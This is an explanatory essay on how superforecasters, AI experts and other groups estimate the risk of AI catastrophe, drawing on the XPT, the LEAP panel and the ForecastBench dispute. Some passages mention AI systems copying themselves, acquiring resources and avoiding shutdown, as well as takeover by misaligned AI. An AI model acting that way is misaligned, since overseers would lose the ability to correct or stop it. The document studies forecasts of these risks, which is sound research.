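In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' median from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the gap remained even when both groups assumed that the technology would arrive.

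Hadshar summarises the teams' arguments. The less worried participants thought it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone, since people would fight back and millions live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. They expected governments to regulate AI and people to keep it away from critical systems. The more worried participants listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented as possible means. They argued that people would hand over control because AI was more efficient, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once.

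None of these claims is easy to check, which makes it harder to rule out bias. For example, a forecaster who thinks a superintelligent machine would struggle to reach remote islands has no direct way to test that.

Superforecasters still took AI risk seriously. When participants divided an extra $10,000 between risks, or decided what 100 new researchers should study, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters ranked nuclear risk above AI only in the survey after the tournament, and only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks. These choices count against the idea that superforecasters had an ideological reason to belittle AI risk.

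### Why didn't the arguments work?

The groups moved closer on extinction from AI. Between the private forecasts and the final ones, the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points but reduced the ratio only from 12 to 8. Karger doubts that the discussions caused much of the change, because news about AI safety may have reassured the experts at the same time. On most questions, the groups converged little.

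Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the disagreement would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it makes more sense if people have limited reasoning ability and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when events are unlikely to embarrass them. Unlike forecasters of next year's election, people making forecasts about 2100 will probably not live to see whether they were wrong.

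The participants in the tournament who were most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also predicted that other people's long-range estimates would be higher than they were.

This explanation resembles the stakes explanation because it implies that a reputation for accuracy keeps people honest only while somebody can check. But it doesn't require anyone to have money or a career at risk, since people often defend beliefs just because they already hold them.

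The evidence also has more innocent explanations. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger notes that the beginning of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line. People who expect a catastrophe in 2070 and people who don't could reasonably make the same forecasts for 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Anyone whose friends all fear AI could also overestimate other people's worries without being motivated by a wish to be right.

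Both pieces of evidence are about the worried side, but superforecasters barely changed their estimates either. If people look for confirmation when nobody can check their answers, we should expect sceptics to do so too.

Another explanation is that much of the argument was bad. Karger followed the discussions and found some excellent and others like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and they would get no further.

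Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had similar complaints. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. This participant's dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Others wanted video calls or suspected that team loyalties had made people stubborn. Participants in a tournament like this may spend only a few hours in real argument over several months.

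### Eleven against eleven

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and a single topic. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics had eight weeks for reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

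Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended. Open Philanthropy also funded the project. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so we can't use the gap between them to estimate how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.

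Both groups estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public began paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Events outside the project may therefore have mattered as much to these participants as the sceptics' arguments.

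Poor engagement no longer explained the disagreement well. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But failure to persuade isn't unusual in such exercises. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried it, about 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

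Participants mainly looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Most had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if that happened, and the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if it didn't.

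A tenfold increase sounds like a good crux, but the sceptics gave the finding only about a 1% chance. For their estimates to be consistent, they must have expected to be at about 0.091% if it did not happen:

(1% × 1%) + (99% × 0.091%) = 0.1%

So they were nearly certain that the answer would barely change their views. The institute calculated that answering this question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Resolving disagreements about economic growth and most of AI's other abilities would narrow it even less.

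The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, though a war between major powers would also have changed their estimates. The sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI systems seeking power. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the concerned participants found much more convincing.

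One crux especially relevant to stakes was whether forecasters' own peers changed their minds, which both groups said would teach them a lot. This could mean that people adopt whatever opinion keeps them in good standing with friends, but the institute thinks it more likely that they would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. But Goldman's argument about independence implies that a group can stay wrong for a long time if its members all wait for each other to change their minds.

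The two sides agreed far more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks (sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%). Sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The median date by which sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

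Some of the agreement between experts and superforecasters on the thousand-year question must come from its broader range of outcomes. The question also counted a halving of the population and very low human wellbeing, neither of which would count as existential catastrophe under the main definition. It isn't clear how much of the agreement this explains, so the two groups' disagreement may not have been mainly about timing. Still, people protecting a reputation for dismissing AI risk would have been unlikely to say 30%.

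The institute traces much of the remaining disagreement to different views of how the world works. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected AI more intelligent than humans to be as dangerous to us. Neither view obviously comes from self-interest, although people may find one easier to believe after years among colleagues who share it.

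### The same people, in odds

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies volunteers for research, and asked them to give their estimates as percentages. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from all causes. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger briefly wondered why he had bothered with either group.

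The researchers then gave the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and this time asked for odds. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before. The median for all causes fell by a similar factor.

Many of these people probably meant that extinction was very unlikely and chose whichever number seemed to express that. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI in an interview and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

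The lower answers aren't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability left. They may have been copying the examples instead of estimating. The second survey introduced both the odds and the examples, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because most experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The main results provide some support for this. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, and experts gave 0.004% for natural causes by 2100, so both groups could use very small numbers when answering in percentages.

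But a much smaller effect could still change the comparison, as a commenter on the announcement pointed out. The last two rows below are hypothetical, and show what would happen to the medians for 2100 if asking for odds reduced both groups' estimates a thousandfold, or reduced the AI experts' estimates ten times further.

| Format effect | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' estimate divided by superforecasters' |
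|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual results) | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Both fall 1,000-fold | 0.00038% | 0.003% | 7.9 |
| Superforecasters fall 1,000-fold, AI experts 10,000-fold | 0.00038% | 0.0003% | 0.8 |

If a different question format lowered both groups' estimates by the same factor, the experts' estimate would still be about eight times as high, although the difference in percentage points would be tiny. If the format affected the experts' answers more than the superforecasters', the gap could disappear or even reverse without any change in either group's stakes or beliefs about AI.

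An AI expert's 3% in the XPT and an AI researcher's 5% in the AI Impacts survey, which worded the question differently, should therefore count as roughly the same answer. The institute could test how much of the XPT gap between experts and superforecasters depends on format by randomly assigning people in both groups to answer in percentages or odds. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the odds format and the rare-event examples on either group.

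## Do forecasts in newer expert panels differ by occupation?

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the largest of the newer forecasting panels, computer scientists, economists, AI industry professionals and policy researchers have given similar forecasts of AI progress. This is evidence against occupation strongly affecting how fast people expect AI to advance. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe estimates, because most of the questions were about AI's abilities and use, and the groups were small enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

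### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey.

| Group | Participants | Where the institute looked for them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI researchers and authors of top-rated conference papers |
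| Industry professionals | 76 | Contributors to leading AI models and staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of prominent US economists, and conferences on AI |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and similar organisations |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of highly accurate forecasters |
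| Public | About 1,400 | Engaged participants in the institute's earlier online studies, weighted to match US adults |

The institute also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI and let invitees recommend colleagues. It grouped people by their current job, so a well-known academic who had moved to an AI company counted as industry.

LEAP's industry group is closer to the frontier of AI than the one in the AI Impacts survey, but its members' stakes still vary, since only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Stakes vary in the policy group too, which includes staff of both the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, and the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. If their stakes biased them in opposite directions, the group's median might not show it.

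Industry professionals were the hardest to recruit. Murphy and colleagues identified 1,640 industry candidates, of whom 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 8% to 11% of candidates in each of the other occupations. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the original invitees but only 8% of respondents.

People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, making up 28% of respondents but only 14% of invitees. The definition was broad and included anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had received money connected with the movement. Murphy and colleagues reduced this group's weight to 12% and found no meaningful change in the overall results. But they could change little even if the two groups' forecasts differed substantially. If affiliated experts gave something a 20% chance and everyone else gave it 10%, the reweighting would lower the average only from 12.8% to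 11.2%.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000 and members of the public $8 per survey. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy. It asks about events as early as the end of 2025 as well as distant ones, so it will eventually be able to check whether the occupations differ in accuracy. It also surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can tell whether a group's forecasts changed because its members changed their minds or because different people answered.

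### The comparison by occupation

Murphy and colleagues compared the four occupations on 68 forecasts from 14 questions for which one direction clearly meant faster AI progress. Comparing all six pairs of occupations on each forecast gave 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20.

Murphy and colleagues consider this similar to what chance would produce. If the comparisons had been independent, chance would have produced 32 or more significant results only about 1% of the time. But the same people answered many of the questions, and several forecasts were about the same thing at different dates, so a few unusually optimistic economists could have produced many of the significant results.

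A total for all six pairs of occupations could also hide a pattern in one of them. Half of the comparisons, 204, involved industry, so if all 32 significant results had been among those, industry would have differed from another group in 16% of them. But Murphy and colleagues saw no systematic differences, and they describe the gaps between the occupations' medians as small. They say the results raise doubts about the popular belief that economists are sceptics and company employees are enthusiasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), for instance, all four occupations gave similar chances that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

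The experts disagreed widely with one another. The figures below are medians for the first forecast and averages for the second. The brackets contain the range of the middle half of individual answers.

| Forecast for 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles | 20% (10–40%) | 8% (3–25%) | 12% (5–29%) |
| Share of the expert panel that will describe AI progress as "rapid" | 23% (10–30%) | 14% (5–19%) | 26% (12–35%) |

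A quarter of the experts expected self-driving vehicles to provide at most 10% of trips, and another quarter expected at least 40%. Even a sizeable difference between occupations would explain little of this spread. If the industry group's average forecast were half a standard deviation above everyone else's, occupation would explain about 4% of the variance.

Superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 69% of the 68 forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. They expected more in drug discovery, forecasting that drugs found with AI would bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

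### Could LEAP detect a moderate difference?

In Wave 2, the institute had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. A standard test comparing two groups of about 60 has roughly a three in four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which statisticians conventionally call medium. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the chance is little more than one in three.

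A randomly chosen expert was 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. For roughly bell-shaped answers, that is a difference of just under 0.3 standard deviations. If economists and industry professionals differed by that much, a single comparison would miss the difference about two times in three. Detecting it reliably would take around 200 people in each group.

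Most comparisons between experts and the public found a significant difference, while fewer of the comparisons between occupations did. This doesn't show that occupation matters less than expertise, because the first set included over a thousand members of the public, and larger samples make differences easier to detect.

If industry had differed from all three other occupations by as much as experts differed from the public, and in the same direction on every forecast, about 80 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant. Only 32 were, so such a broad gap is unlikely. A gap of the same size between industry and only one other occupation should have produced about 40 significant comparisons. Because the answers were not independent, 32 is too close to 40 to rule out that narrower gap.

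### A prediction about the panel

The "rapid" progress forecast in the table was the subject of a correction. The institute had described three possible states of AI in 2030, including a slow scenario in which AI is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario, but the institute had asked participants what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

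The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why these are different questions, crediting another writer, Yarrow Bouchard, with first noticing the problem. Suppose an economist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to say that it has. Her average prediction for the panel is

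(20% × 80%) + (80% × 10%) = 24%

Another economist who was certain that progress would not be rapid would also answer 24% if he thought that 24% of the panel would call it rapid anyway.

We can't easily tell which question people thought they were answering. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. The institute changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking the question this way by arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid" progress, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes in 2030. It also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the results.

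Three of the 14 questions in the comparison by occupation were about what panelists would say in the future. An enthusiastic engineer and a sceptical professor who both know that the panel is mixed could predict the same vote while disagreeing completely about AI, so these questions may have made the occupations look more alike than they are.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

The most recent comparison of when experts and superforecasters expect highly capable AI comes from LEAP's eighth wave, which ran in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

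The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. That three-year gap is much smaller than the median expert's own uncertainty, which ran from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065.

In the 2022 XPT, by contrast, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did, though the organisers defined it differently. The newer panel's experts did not expect powerful AI sooner than its superforecasters did, so there is no such gap to attribute to a professional stake in talking up AI. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

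The eighth wave was also the first to repeat an earlier question. In 2025 and again in 2026, participants rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. These are the average expected levels among people who answered both times:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
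| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in nine months. The same people answered both times, so new recruits did not cause the change. But participants can read the panel's earlier results, so some may have moved towards the others' answers instead of reaching the same conclusion independently.

A high level on this scale means that AI will be important, whether its effects are good or bad. An AI that cured most diseases and one that killed most people could both reach level 10.

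### How likely is mass death?

The institute asked about catastrophe directly in the ninth wave, in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), participants estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, and once on the assumption that it would be rapid. These are the experts' medians:

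| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. In that case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI, compared with about 30% if progress is slow.

LEAP's experts seem less worried than the AI experts in the XPT, who gave a median of 12% by 2100 for a catastrophe with the same death toll. The XPT's experts weren't asked to assume any particular rate of progress, yet their estimate is higher than the one LEAP's experts gave even for rapid progress. The XPT's experts had signed up specifically to forecast existential risks, while LEAP's had joined a general survey about AI. LEAP also includes many economists and policy researchers. The way each panel was selected may therefore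 explain some of the difference, although four years of news about AI could have contributed too.

The institute's written summary gives these medians for the experts as a whole, not by occupation, so we can't tell from it whether occupations agree about mass death. The earlier agreement between occupations was on subjects such as self-driving cars, investment and electricity, and people can have the same expectations about those while disagreeing about danger.

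For a rough illustration, treat any progress short of rapid as slow. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and accepts the experts' medians should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at

(20% × 10%) + (80% × 2%) = 3.6%

Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 40% would raise this only to 5.2%. Someone who kept that chance at 20% but thought rapid progress carried a 50% risk of catastrophe would arrive at 11.6%. Beliefs about what powerful AI would do can therefore affect a forecast more than beliefs about when it will arrive. In the XPT, too, most of the disagreement about extinction remained when both groups assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

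Experts also expect rapid AI progress to bring large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the tenth wave in June and July 2026, the median expert forecast an average US life expectancy of 95 in 2100 if progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow. The median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was about 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. An industry professional and a safety researcher could both accept all of these forecasts and still disagree about whether to slow AI down.

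The ninth wave also covered a much milder harm, an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance of this by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. So superforecasters don't play down every danger from AI. In the eighth wave, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

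That 42% is a reason to be careful with LEAP's public sample. When Pew asked a randomly recruited sample a similar question in 2024, only 17% expected a positive effect. The wording and dates differed, but people who enjoy long online forecasting surveys may also be unusually fond of technology, and weighting by age, education or party can't correct for that.

Another recent panel had the right mix of people to compare judgments of severe risks by occupation. MIT Sloan (2026) describes the 272 participants as experts from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries. Saeri and colleagues reported the panel's results only in aggregate. They acknowledge that some panelists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and argue that anonymous collection and aggregate reporting limit the influence of those interests. Anonymity probably does reduce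 posturing, but aggregation can't remove a bias that most panelists share, and it prevents readers from checking whether industry participants answered differently.

### Economists and AI specialists on growth

The Forecasting Research Institute's researchers also released a working paper in 2026 on AI's economic effects, based on a separate survey of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Combining industry and policy experts makes that group a poor test of stakes, for the same reason that LEAP's policy group is. The economists could have company stakes too, because the group could include economists employed by leading AI companies. Selection was also severe, as the researchers sent more than 2,200 invitations to industry professionals, including some duplicates, and ended up with a sample of about 27.

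Participants forecast outcomes such as economic growth under different scenarios for AI progress, along with the probability of each scenario. The paper then divides the total variance in the forecasts into three parts:

total variance = variance between scenarios + disagreement between forecasters within a scenario + forecasters' own uncertainty within a scenario

The first part is large when growth depends a lot on how capable AI becomes and people are unsure which scenario will happen. The second is large when people disagree about growth even when they assume the same AI scenario. The third reflects how unsure each person is about growth in a given scenario.

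This helps show whether economic forecasts depend more on AI's abilities or on the consequences of those abilities, but it does not measure differences between occupations. Two economists and two engineers might all expect 6% growth if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. If two of the four give rapid progress a 40% chance, they expect average growth of 3.6%. The other two, who give it a 10% chance, expect 2.4%.

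Occupation explains all of the disagreement if both of the higher forecasts come from the engineers, and none of it if one comes from an engineer and the other from an economist. The paper's decomposition would be identical in both cases because the four forecasts are the same. To measure the effect of occupation, the researchers would have to split the disagreement again, into differences between the occupations' averages and differences among people in the same occupation. They would also need to do this for the scenario probabilities, since an industry stake might make someone expect more capable AI without changing their view of its economic effects.

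## Can superforecasters serve as a neutral baseline?

Superforecasters neither build AI nor campaign against it, and they have good records, so they look like a useful check on everyone else. The argument for treating their estimate as a neutral baseline has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superforecasters have no relevant stake in whether AI is dangerous.
2. Their skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to AI catastrophe.
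3. Other people should therefore start from the superforecasters' estimate, and suspect bias or error in any group that departs far from it.

The argument for using superforecasters as a neutral baseline requires both that they forecast well and that they have no stake in AI. A dairy farmer may have no stake, but nobody would base policy on her estimate. A skilled forecaster who does have a stake is in the same position as any other expert with one.

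The first premise was close to true in 2022, when the XPT's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, but it has become less true since. The second premise has bigger problems, because superforecasters have underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts have, although this doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

### What superforecasters have to lose

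Some superforecasters forecast for a living. Good Judgment, the company that certifies many of them, sells their forecasts to governments, charities and businesses. This work gives them no obvious reason to play down the risk of AI catastrophe, since a government that feared one would presumably want more forecasts.

Reputation is a more likely source of bias. Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This doesn't always lead to a low forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland estimates the chance that AI will solve one of the great open problems in mathematics. He starts from the fact that these problems are about a century old on average and that mathematicians have solved only one, but he still gives a 40% chance by 2030,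 about twice the typical forecast. Human extinction, however, has never happened, and a forecaster with a reputation for trusting base rates would find a high estimate awkward to defend.

The usual way of scoring forecasts also favours low estimates of extinction. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p that a forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

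Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On most questions, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving her honest probability. But nobody would be left to score forecasts after an extinction, so if she gives extinction a probability of p, the only score she can ever receive is p², which is lowest when p is zero. Someone who says 3% will always score worse than someone who says 0.38%, even if 3% is the better estimate.

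The difference is tiny (0.0009 compared with 0.00001), and the XPT did not score participants on their own estimates of extinction. At most, they may have brought a habit from other tournaments.

Since 2022, superforecasters have also faced competition from AI. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI system that answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. People whose income depends on human judgement beating machines have a reason to doubt that AI is advancing quickly. That doubt could lower their estimates of catastrophe, since experts in LEAP gave much lower estimates when they assumed slow progress.

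This stake can't explain the XPT's results, because the tournament ended just before ChatGPT appeared, when AI forecasters threatened nobody's income. It could affect what superforecasters say now, though it can also push the other way. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, and discloses that he has been working with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. He has good reasons for changing his mind, including the models' tournament results, but a suspicious reader could explain either opinion by his interests at the time.

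### The ForecastBench dispute

In 2026, Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute argued publicly about whether AI had caught up with superforecasters. The institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. Half of the overall score comes from questions built on data series, such as share prices and temperatures, and half from "market questions" taken from public forecasting platforms.

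In results published in February, LEAP's participants predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters on this benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, though they should have given the latest if fear of being replaced had made them sceptical.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to the institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish". Many of those who predicted an early AI win had added that it would mean little, because the benchmark is full of weather, sports and financial data that suit machines, and because one of the many AI systems entered might win by luck. A self-interested forecaster might concede the date but play down its importance. An honest one would do the same if the benchmark had these flaws, which the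 institute's full report also mentioned.

In April, superforecasters still led. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* described their advantage on market questions as striking, with a Brier score of about 0.039 compared with 0.059 for the best AI. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system had also moved ahead of them on market questions.

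Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024, and that they had mostly worked alone and made few updates, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also questioned whether the leading systems were forecasting at all. An older model, GPT-4.5, had largely copied the market prices included in its instructions, and its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

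These are good objections, and the institute lists the age of the human forecasts among its own caveats. But the forecasts were nearly as old in April, and the superforecasters had worked alone then too. Good Judgment mentioned both problems then but did not treat them as reasons to doubt its own lead. We would expect a company with a stake in the result to apply its standards a little unevenly like this.

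In an outside analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated that, by 11 August, none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had beaten the market prices supplied with the questions, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to meeting this demanding standard.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran the most recent direct contest between human and AI forecasters, in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. For now, the best humans and the best AI systems appear to be about level on short-range questions. The Forecasting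 Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026.

A company's public arguments are weak evidence of what its forecasters privately believe. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 went against their interest, so it is stronger evidence of their beliefs than anything Good Judgment wrote on their behalf.

### The skilled forecasters who said 25%

Superforecasters have also given very different estimates, though the baseline argument assumes a single one. In 2022, 13 forecasters from Samotsvety, a small group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe happened before AI was advanced enough to attempt a takeover. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median of 2.13% for a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

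The difference between the questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Samotsvety's 25% assumes no earlier catastrophe. If the chance of one were 10%, removing that assumption would lower the figure only to about 22.5% (0.9 × 25%). A takeover also might not kill a tenth of humanity. If only half of takeovers did, the figure would fall further, to about 11%, which is still five times the XPT's.

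The two groups also belonged to different communities. Samotsvety published its forecasts on a forum for effective altruists, and several of its members had ties to that movement or to AI safety. Only 9% of the XPT's superforecasters had ever attended an effective altruism meetup. Samotsvety's higher estimate could come from a stake in a community's beliefs, from selection, or from knowing more about AI. Its members had probably spent longer on the question, but the XPT's sample was several times larger.

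Skilled forecasters in different communities thus disagreed about as much as the XPT's experts and superforecasters did. Using skilled forecasters' estimates as a baseline means first choosing a community, a choice that a neutral baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How the XPT's forecasts turned out

Most superforecasters earned the title in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. Murphy and colleagues describe the standard as finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year. The tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitics, and superforecasters are still good at forecasting politics. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts for 16 American elections with prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. The superforecasters' forecasts from the day before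 the vote had an average Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for the market (lower is better). One race was still too close to call, but the superforecasters stayed ahead whichever way it went.

But forecasts of AI catastrophe, unlike election forecasts, can't draw on polls or many precedents, or be checked against a result within days. The closest available test is how well superforecasters have predicted other developments in AI.

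The XPT provides a neutral baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results for the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and these experts were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

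Individual forecasters could not, however, beat two very simple rules. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend.

On AI, the two groups were further apart. These are the probabilities that each gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
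| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, although they too thought each outcome less likely than not.

The experts' higher expectations for technology did not always make their forecasts more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected more from new technology in general, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. We can't tell from the AI questions alone whether they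 had real insight or were just optimistic about technology.

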